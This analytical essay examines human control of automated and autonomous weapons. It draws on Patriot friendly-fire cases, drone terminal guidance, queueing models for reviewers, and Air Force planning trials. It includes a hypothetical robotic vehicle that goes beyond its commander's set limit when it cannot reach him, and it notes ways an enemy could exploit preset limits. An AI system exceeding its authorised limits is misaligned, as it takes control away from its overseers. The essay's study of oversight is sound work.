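One objection to slower approval is that it gives an advantage to an enemy with fewer scruples. Amoroso and colleagues reply that part of the time AI seems to save is not a real saving. In their example of nuclear early warning, software may detect a launch sooner, but leaders then need extra time to find out whether the warning is true. Similarly, an army that cuts target preparation from hours to minutes by dropping its checks saves time only by accepting more errors. Their argument is weaker where software can also speed up the checking, for instance by finding the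 newest image of a site. They do not measure how much time is left after a proper check, which will differ between systems.

A more serious weakness is that an army could satisfy their condition on paper. It could write in its manual that reviewers are able to assess every recommendation, while its headquarters gave them 20 seconds to do so. The scholars set no minimum time and no maximum error rate. A ministry that adopted the proposal could also require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted targets, and suspend approvals by any team that fell below it.

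## Setting limits in advance when there is no time to approve each shot

When a missile will arrive in a few seconds, nobody has time to check it as carefully as an officer could check a warehouse. But before activating a weapon, a commander can set advance limits on what types of target it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. She makes her judgement when she switches the weapon on, and the software applies those limits to whatever it detects.

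Setting limits in advance is harder than approving a single shot, because the person must consider everything the limits could cover instead of one object. She needs to know what traffic crosses the area, what else flies at the same speed as the threat, and which routes her own aircraft take home.

### What each limit prevents and what it gives up

Suppose a commander has an automatic gun to protect an air base from attack drones. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

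A commander can set an automatic gun to fire only within 2 km of the base and block the sector over a nearby village. This spares aircraft further away and keeps stray rounds off the houses, but a drone that approaches over the village will get through. Blocked sectors also need updating when friendly forces move. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

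A time limit on automatic mode reduces the chance that a friendly aircraft crosses the area while the gun can fire without approval. If a friendly helicopter crosses unannounced about once every ten hours, the chance of at least one crossing is 63% over ten hours and about 5% over half an hour. But the base is unprotected if an attack comes after the permission expires, and an officer who has to renew it every half hour may soon do so without thinking.

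**Target type.** The commander can restrict the gun to objects, so that it never fires at a mechanic on the runway or a soldier who is surrendering. She then can't use it against infantry storming the base. Crewed aircraft are also objects, so she should restrict the gun further, to missiles and uncrewed drones. This limit fails whenever the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for one of these.

**Speed and heading** are more dependable criteria than the software's classification of an object because radar measures them directly. An airliner cruises at about 250 m/s, so a gun that fires only at objects faster than 600 m/s will not fire at airliners. It will also not fire at drones flying at 50 m/s or at cruise missiles that fly no faster than an airliner. Requiring the object to be heading for the base protects passing traffic but not friendly aircraft coming in to land, and it delays the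 response to an attacker that turns toward the base late.

A cap on the **number of shots** stops the gun after four engagements until somebody re-enables it. This prevents one software fault from destroying a whole squadron, but it doesn't make the first shot safer. An enemy who knows about the cap can also send five drones, so that the gun has stopped by the time the fifth arrives.

**Shutdown conditions.** The gun switches itself off if it fails a self-test, loses track of its own position or receives a warning that a friendly aircraft is in trouble. This stops it from operating in circumstances the commander did not have in mind. However, an enemy may be able to cause a shutdown, for instance by jamming the satellite signals the gun uses to find its position.

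Several limits together work better than one, but often by less than multiplying their error rates would imply. If two limits would each permit fire on a tenth of harmless aircraft, both together would permit it on a hundredth only if their errors are independent. A friendly fighter returning to its base is fast, descending and heading straight for the defended area, so it may meet three of the criteria for a threat at once.

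### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

American air-defence crews work under a weapons-control status, which tells them how sure they must be before they fire.

- Weapons free: they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

A senior air-defence commander normally sets the weapons control status for an area, and crews cannot loosen it themselves. The status governs people's decisions to fire, but the weapon's operating mode determines whether it needs such a decision before firing.

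On a warship, the captain decides when the Phalanx gun goes into automatic mode and can delegate this decision to the officer running the combat centre. In that mode, the gun checks an object's speed and course and whether it could hit the ship. It does not check for the coded reply that identifies friendly aircraft. Its range of roughly 1.5 km limits the area it can fire into, which is one reason navies accept such a simple test.

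Aegis lets a crew set narrower rules. Officers write what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which specify the speed, altitude, heading and other features a radar track must have before the system reacts in a given way. The system might only alert the crew to one kind of track but fire on another. The captain can allow automatic fire against fast, low missiles and still require a person to make every decision about aircraft. He can also use the keyed switch that Montgomery described to prevent any launch.

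Patriot gave its crews less choice. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Once the system was in automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence what it did.

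Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little else to hit at that altitude, and a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step. Hawley thinks apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper warning about the risks in 1992, but he says it had no effect.

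### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification signal, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.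 The board of inquiry thought that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a better view of the surrounding airspace.

The crew were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement. The fault lay largely in the limits they were given, which allowed a descending aircraft with a broken transponder to count as a missile.

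### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In April a battery's system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, no such missile existed, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. To prepare for a possible engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the false target's expected position, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

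The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a slightly different version of the official finding, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they were engaging the F/A-18. On either account, agreement between the three sites added no safety, because the operators at all three believed there was a missile when there was none.

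The standby rule was an advance limit, and it seemed sensible. It failed because an order intended only to prepare the machine released it to fire. Commanders who improvise a limit during a war need to check what the system will do when someone lifts it.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery can get approval, so in practice this took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more of them at the areas Patriot was defending, so the restriction harmed no one.

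### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. Automatic operation contributed to this success, so any remedy that slowed Patriot down would have risked losing some of it.

The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly all the air traffic in this war was friendly.

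The number of observations matters as much as the faults. With about 60 Patriot units and so many friendly flights, the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would, for example, produce two wrong classifications in two million observations.

The board also notes that Patriot had no general air-defence role in that war. It was deployed to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Its crews were therefore already limited to target types that excluded aircraft. Patriot still shot down two aircraft, because the system classified them as missiles or found them where it had predicted a missile would be.

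The board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft as well as a greater role for operators. Training better operators would take longer. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

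The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

Slides from a class on Patriot, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), suggest why crews kept using automatic mode despite their doubts about it. A missile that got through might kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch might kill fewer than ten, so a crew that feared a chemical warhead could reason that even a very unreliable alarm justified a shot. That reasoning is sound only if real missiles make up more than a tiny share of the alarms.

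### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

People can make the same mistake without an automatic mode. On 22 December 2024, F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, protecting the carrier, mistook one for an incoming missile and launched two interceptors, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser shot down one jet and narrowly missed another, but nobody was killed.

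Navy investigators blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, weak cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, according to the summary that Seawaves published. Forceful backup means that a sailor who sees a superior making a mistake speaks up and keeps objecting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites rushed training and failed equipment, so equipment as well as people contributed to the error. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use it.

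The Tornado and the Gettysburg's jet were each flying back towards a place that their own side was defending, and each looked like an attacker. More human control would not by itself have saved the Navy's jet. A corridor that the cruiser's weapons could not fire into might have saved it, as long as the pilots stayed inside and the ships kept the corridor up to date while the carrier moved. But the corridor would also have given an enemy missile a safe way in.

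Because investigators studied only failures, these cases cannot tell us whether people or machines make this mistake more often.

### What a supervisor can stop in 5, 15 or 60 seconds

If a weapon fires by itself unless somebody objects, human control depends on the veto window, the time in which a supervisor can still stop the shot. The table gives rough estimates for a trained person at a working console. Nobody appears to have published measurements for real weapon crews.

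| Veto window | What the supervisor can probably do | What will probably take too long |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Press stop, if already watching and expecting a friendly aircraft | Work out what an unexpected alarm means |
| 15 seconds | Check one track's speed, altitude and identification reply | Ask another unit |
| 60 seconds | Repeat the identification signal, watch for a change of course, make one short call | Resolve conflicting reports |

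The best evidence on takeover times comes from cars. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers of a self-driving car to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A weapon operator has more training than these ordinary drivers, but also has to make a harder decision than how to steer.

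The figures also hold only if the supervisor is paying attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. An air-defence crew may wait for weeks. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

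A full minute helps only if the crew has something to check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but only a poor link to headquarters. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the aircraft's destruction. That might have been enough time to call a better-informed headquarters.

With some weapons, the crew can still intervene after launch. A Patriot crew can abort the interceptor in flight, and an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s needs 25 seconds to reach an aircraft 25 km away, which is about how far away the Tornado was. A Phalanx crew can stop the gun but cannot call back rounds already in the air. Human control of Phalanx therefore depends almost entirely on the limits the captain sets beforehand.

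### Drones that finish an attack after losing the link

The problem is different for small attack drones in Ukraine, because the operator can't veto a strike when the enemy jams the signal. The signal also tends to fail in the last few hundred metres of flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a vehicle on the video and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link goes dead.

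When a drone loses its link close to the target, the operator has already chosen the target, the place, the weapon and, within seconds, the time, but the situation can still change. A drone flying at 25 m/s that loses its link 500 m from the target has 20 seconds left. In that time a civilian car can pull up beside the targeted vehicle, or its crew can climb out with their hands raised. The software can also lose the vehicle behind smoke and start tracking a similar one. Designers can make the drone abandon the attack if the match becomes doubtful, but an image tracker won't detect a surrender unless they have trained it to.

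A drone that follows a marked vehicle carries out a decision a person has already made. If it loses that vehicle and looks for another, it is an autonomous weapon. Both kinds of drone may use the same camera and processor, so an outside observer may not be able to tell which kind hit a lorry.

Several accounts from 2025 describe the first kind. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In July the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. After the 1 June attack on Russian bomber bases, Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target. Parked bombers on a military airfield are about the most favourable case,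 since they don't move and few civilians are near them.

There is much less evidence that drones have chosen their own targets. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues write in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. Whether this is true depends on what "fully" means, because Phalanx has selected its own targets for decades, but it fairly describes what armed forces have publicly confirmed about attack drones.

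If Bondar's estimate is right, it is a strong military reason to let drones carry on without a link. But the defenders of a ship have a stronger case for firing without approval, because they get only one attempt, whereas an attacker who fails often loses only a cheap drone and can try again.

### The argument for control by design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest. His reason is that people make these decisions in a hurry, under stress and with poor information.

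Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van approaching after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. He disputes the standard view that only a person on the spot can read the context. He argues that if cues such as timing and movement are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by fear and fatigue. He answers the objection that battlefields are too unpredictable for a model by arguing that they are also too unpredictable for a tired person with seconds to decide.

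He concludes that the balance between missed threats and civilian harm is a matter of policy, which commanders should settle beforehand and engineers should build into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing single shots. Designers, buyers and commanders would each answer for their own part, and honest mistakes would be treated differently from negligence.

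The argument works well where the person and the machine have the same data, as with the altitude that the crew of USS Vincennes misread. Its weak point is that it assumes the person knows nothing more than the system does. A soldier may know, for example, that a baker drives a white van down the street every morning. A Patriot crew with a working radio could have learned that two Tornados were about to land.

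Santoro's operators would also face the vigilance problem, since watching for a rare breakdown is at least as dull as watching for a rare missile. A breakdown may also be hard to see in time. For example, Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003 were too few to reveal a trend.

Moving control into design also makes design reviews far more important, and the Pentagon wants some of them to go faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the defence secretary's September memo seeks to cut one approval process for counter-drone systems from months to days or weeks. The change applies to systems that have already passed testing, and sharing hazard assessments may avoid duplicate work. But if nobody checks each shot, a hazard that the reviewers miss may go unnoticed until the weapon kills someone.

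### Meaningful human command

Two proposals describe what a commander would delegate to the machine. Both replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", but they differ in how much freedom they give the machine.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a system that nobody will be able to supervise. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive telling doctors what to do if she can no longer decide for herself. The commander's directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for later review.

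The commander would rehearse in simulation beforehand. In the simulation, engineers would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds so that she could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for months. She would then have time to think, which she will not have during the real event.

Hepworth and colleagues start from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why but lets them decide how. The machine would act within the commander's intent, as a junior officer does. They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to ask before doing anything that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour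 anyway because delay could kill the soldier, and the commander approves afterwards.

Most people would want an ambulance to behave like that, but in a weapon the same behaviour would be alarming, because the limits would loosen when nobody could intervene. A drone told to destroy a launcher and stay out of a town might enter the town because its software gave the launcher higher priority. Devitt's version is safer for weapons because her system can take only the actions that the commander authorised. It will sometimes miss a useful action that a sensible officer would have taken, but that is a better mistake than exceeding the limits.

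### When somebody unexpected enters the area

Control by design and meaningful human command are both difficult because a commander sets limits using what she knows when she activates the weapon, and other people move afterward. In a statement that Devitt quotes, the Red Cross says autonomous weapons carry risks because of "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects".

Past traffic is a poor guide in a war. A road that carried one car an hour last week may fill with fleeing families an hour after shelling starts. The 5% risk estimate in the air-base example would then be far too low, and the commander could not tell from her desk. An enemy who works out the limits can also exploit them, for example by moving launchers along the same road as the refugees.

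Devitt concedes much of this. She cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to change what happens to patients, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. She replies that a machine, unlike an illness, can be restricted to a small set of actions that people have thought through. This restriction makes the weapon more predictable, but it has no effect on who walks into its path.

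A commander could set the weapon to shut down when it detects people. That helps if its sensors can detect them, but a radar that tracks missiles will not find a family in a cellar. Santoro might answer that a hurried operator would not find them either, and he would often be right. But an operator with a live picture could still notice a column of cars and hold fire without identifying the passengers.

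The objection is weakest where very little can enter the area. A gun that fires only at supersonic objects diving at a ship is unlikely to mistake civilians for its target. The objection is strongest for a weapon that waits near a road for "military vehicles", because buses, ambulances and people use the road too. If that weapon has no communications link, the only remaining protection is a limit on how long it stays active. The commander should base that limit on how quickly the road could fill up, rather than on how long she expects to wait for a target.

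## Using fewer people to supervise more machines

A commander who relies on limits set in advance doesn't need anyone to approve each shot. If she requires a person to approve every engagement, she needs enough approvers to handle every request, however much of the other work software takes over. Suppose 100 people find, identify and approve targets, and ten of them do the approving. Software that did all the other work would cut the staff to ten. If it also found three times as many targets, she would need 30 approvers, because a person must review each proposed target.

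### Fan-out

Operating one drone has often taken several people, and armed forces have long wanted to invert that ratio, as *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". In its simplest form,

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

- NT, the neglect time, is how long a machine can work acceptably without contact.
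- IT, the interaction time, is how long each contact takes.

While the operator deals with one machine, NT / IT others can work alone, where NT is the time a machine can run unattended and IT is the time the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can fly by itself for 19.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, 39 drones can fly alone while the operator deals with another, so one person can handle 40.

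That figure assumes the operator responds the moment a drone needs her. The engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with others, or because she is slow to notice and grasp a new situation, as Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, explain. With WT for the total wait per contact, the formula becomes

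fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds would cut the fan-out in the example from 40 to about 20. The operator may be no busier, but each drone stops performing its task while it waits.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated identical, independent drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* and found that counting these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. The predicted number fell by 36% even when the drones acted by themselves and the operator handled only exceptions. Those cuts would reduce the 40 drones above to about 13 and 26. Replacing approval with a veto therefore raises fan-out, but by less than the simple formula predicts.

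Real teams may also mix machines whose requests differ in length and urgency. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one operator supervises aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles together. A single average for NT or IT would describe such a team poorly.

### How a queue forms

Suppose 60 drones each send one request every 20 minutes, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds on average to answer. Three requests arrive each minute and take 1.5 minutes to answer, which is enough work to keep 1.5 reviewers constantly busy.

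Two reviewers can handle the average load, but some requests still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. If arrivals and review times vary at random, as queueing theory usually assumes, both reviewers are busy when 64% of requests arrive. Those requests wait a minute on average, because the two reviewers can answer four requests a minute, only one more than arrive on average. The mean wait over all requests is about 39 seconds. A third reviewer raises the spare capacity to three requests a minute. Only 24% of requests then have to wait, for 20 seconds on average, and the overall mean falls to about 5 seconds.

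Some requests wait much longer than the average. With two reviewers, nearly a quarter of requests wait more than a minute before anyone looks at them, compared with about 1% with three. If a target will be gone in a minute, a third reviewer greatly reduces the chance that approval comes too late.

Now suppose an attack triples the requests to nine a minute.

| Reviewers | Mean wait with 3 requests a minute | Mean wait with 9 requests a minute |
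|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 s | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 5 s | Keeps growing |
| 5 | Under 1 s | 46 s |
| 6 | Under 1 s | 8 s |

Three reviewers can answer six requests a minute, so the backlog grows by three every minute. After ten minutes about 30 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes. Real attacks could be worse, because requests would come in bursts. If all 60 drones sent a request at once, three reviewers taking exactly 30 seconds per request would start on the last ones after nine and a half minutes.

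Keeping reviewers fully busy is a poor goal, even during an attack. In a model of people working with surveillance robots, *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) prescribes a rest once an operator is busy more than 85% of the time, and aims for 70%. Six reviewers could cope with the attack while busy 75% of the time, but five would be busy 90% of the time, which is over the upper limit. In quiet periods, the six would be busy only a quarter of the time, so three or four of them would seem unnecessary to anyone looking for savings.

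Reviewers usually respond to a backlog by checking each request faster. If three reviewers cut their checks from 30 seconds to 10, the mean wait would fall to under 2 seconds, even with nine requests a minute. They can do this immediately and without permission, whereas extra reviewers take time to train and a new approval rule needs an order from above. Everyone can also see the backlog on the screen, while errors from faster checks may go unnoticed for weeks or forever. Swaroop and colleagues' participants hurried in the same way under a timer they were free to overrun.

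### Other ways to shorten the queue

Adding reviewers reduces delay without adding errors, provided the new reviewers are as good as the existing ones, but it gives up some of the saving in staff. Sharing reviewers between units can achieve part of the same effect without adding staff. Two separate teams, each with two reviewers and 60 drones, would have a mean wait of 39 seconds. If the same four people shared all 120 drones, the mean wait would be about 15 seconds, because reviewers who would have been idle on one team could help when the other was busy. Sharing works less well if an attack hits both units at once, or if a reviewer has to get to know an area she has not been watching.

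A commander could also let reviewers approve targets in groups. One 60-second check of a column of ten vehicles takes a fifth of the time of ten 30-second checks. But if each vehicle independently has a 2% chance of being a wrong target, there is an 18% chance that the column contains at least one. A reviewer looking at the whole column could easily miss a bus between two army lorries. The screen should at least let her reject one vehicle and approve the rest, since otherwise she may approve the bus to avoid rejecting the whole column.

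Reviewing only uncertain cases, with software acting alone on the clear ones, saves less time than it seems to. If the software handled two-thirds of the nine requests a minute, only three would reach a person, as on a quiet day. But these would be the hard ones. If each took a minute instead of 30 seconds, they would fill the time of three reviewers completely, and the queue would keep growing. Nobody would see the errors that the software made with confidence. (How a system can recognise that it is unsure is a separate problem.)

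In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots learn when to interrupt their operator and when to carry on alone, based partly on the length of the queue, so that the team spends less time idle. This is sensible for routine jobs, but an armed drone that followed such a policy might send fewer requests when its operator was busy, which would often be during an attack.

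Finally, a commander could let the weapon engage unless a person vetoes it. This puts people "on the loop", an arrangement anticipated for future systems in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. The queue would no longer delay the weapon, but three reviewers could still check only six of the nine engagements each minute, so the other three would go ahead unchecked. Overload would therefore cause more wrong engagements, whereas under an approval rule it causes more missed threats. The worse error depends on the target, so a force could set a different rule for each type, as Aegis allows.

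### What the 18th Airborne Corps and the Air Force report

The best-known claim about saving personnel is Probasco's, that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. She interviewed the corps, contractors and a Pentagon office between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, so her account largely reflects the views of people who built or used the system. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a Field Artillery Association article, goes further and claims that the corps and its partners cut the life cycle of a target from days to minutes. But the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

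The chain of command still had to give approval, and much of the saving probably came from other work. Probasco writes that without Maven, soldiers collect and process the data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand.

Reviewers would be under far more pressure if the Army reached the 1,000 decisions an hour it hopes for. A team of 20 would have an average of 72 seconds per decision, but only if no one was ever idle. Because requests arrive at random, a team with no idle time would face an ever-growing queue. For the reviewers to be busy no more than 75% of the time, the average review could take at most 54 seconds.

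In a real war, a force may have enough people to review every target. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would have taken about seven reviewers working around the clock, or ten if they were busy 70% of the time. With three shifts, that is 30 people. The true number would be higher, because proper reviews also need fresh images and analysts to fetch them. But a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can surely provide a few dozen reviewers, and cutting them would save very little.

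The U.S. Air Force has tested planning software in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team built the tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' plans with those of military staff. All the results in the table are the Air Force's own. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the first two, and Henley's official article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the third.

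| Trial in 2025 | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No figure given | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

In DASH 2 the software chose weapons for targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. One proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Both statements can be true, since people make bad plans too. But such mistakes are hard to spot, and Claude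 concluded that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, for about 20 problems. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take one person 50 hours. In practice an officer would look at a few for each problem, so the software's ranking would determine which ones she saw. The Air Force also reported that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. One flaw had therefore made about a fifth of those recommendations invalid, and a reviewer unaware of it could have approved the same mistake many times.

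In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, gave several reasons for caution about the software's apparent win in DASH 3. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which people forgot under pressure but the software retained. The company with the best tool had also reformatted all the data for it beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

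The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% covers all the people's plans. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best people, on problems the staff had trained for. Even so, the gap is large, and experienced planners might not close it.

A commander can't work out from these figures how many reviewers she needs. She would have to know how long a person takes to check a machine's plan and how many bad plans that person catches. The trials have continued in 2026, and the Air Force again reported faster decisions in a follow-up experiment called MASH (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Researchers collected data on operators' workload in the latest DASH trial, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. If the Air Force published that data along with the share of bad plans reviewers caught,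 outsiders could estimate how many machines one person can realistically supervise.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. A four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component. Until the command exists, an interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring troops, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly and test them in exercises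 and, when possible, in combat.

Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap drones alongside a few expensive weapons. MeriTalk reports that the administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, although that request depends on a separate budget bill.

This makes an approval rule harder to keep, though it doesn't change who must approve an attack. At a fan-out of 40 drones per reviewer, a force with 10,000 armed drones in the air would need 250 reviewers on duty at any moment, or 750 across three shifts, before allowing for queues or surges. Hegseth also announced new military specialities and career paths for autonomous warfare. If the services train thousands of people to launch and repair drones but few to check targets, commanders will soon be unable to review every request, and dropping the approval rule will seem necessary.

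### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automatic systems such as industrial plants. Designers often see the operator as the unreliable part of a system, so they automate as much as they can. The operator still has to do whatever the designers could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. A failure usually means that something unusual has happened, so handling it takes more skill than normal work. But skill fades without practice, and an operator who rarely intervenes gets little practice.

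Supervisors who rarely intervene lose their understanding of what the machines are doing as well as their skill at controlling them. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has been watching 60 drones without controlling any of them gets no such time before an emergency. The waits that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost situation awareness are one measure of this problem.

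Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors can supervise a machine only because they used to do its work by hand. Many officers who now check Maven's proposals must have learned to recognize a bad target by compiling target lists without it. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer will gain that experience, and the next generation may know only how to operate the software.

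Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. A force that counts only the salaries it saves will overestimate the benefit of automation. Reviewers need regular practice at preparing targets by hand and responding to simulated failures, though instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of.

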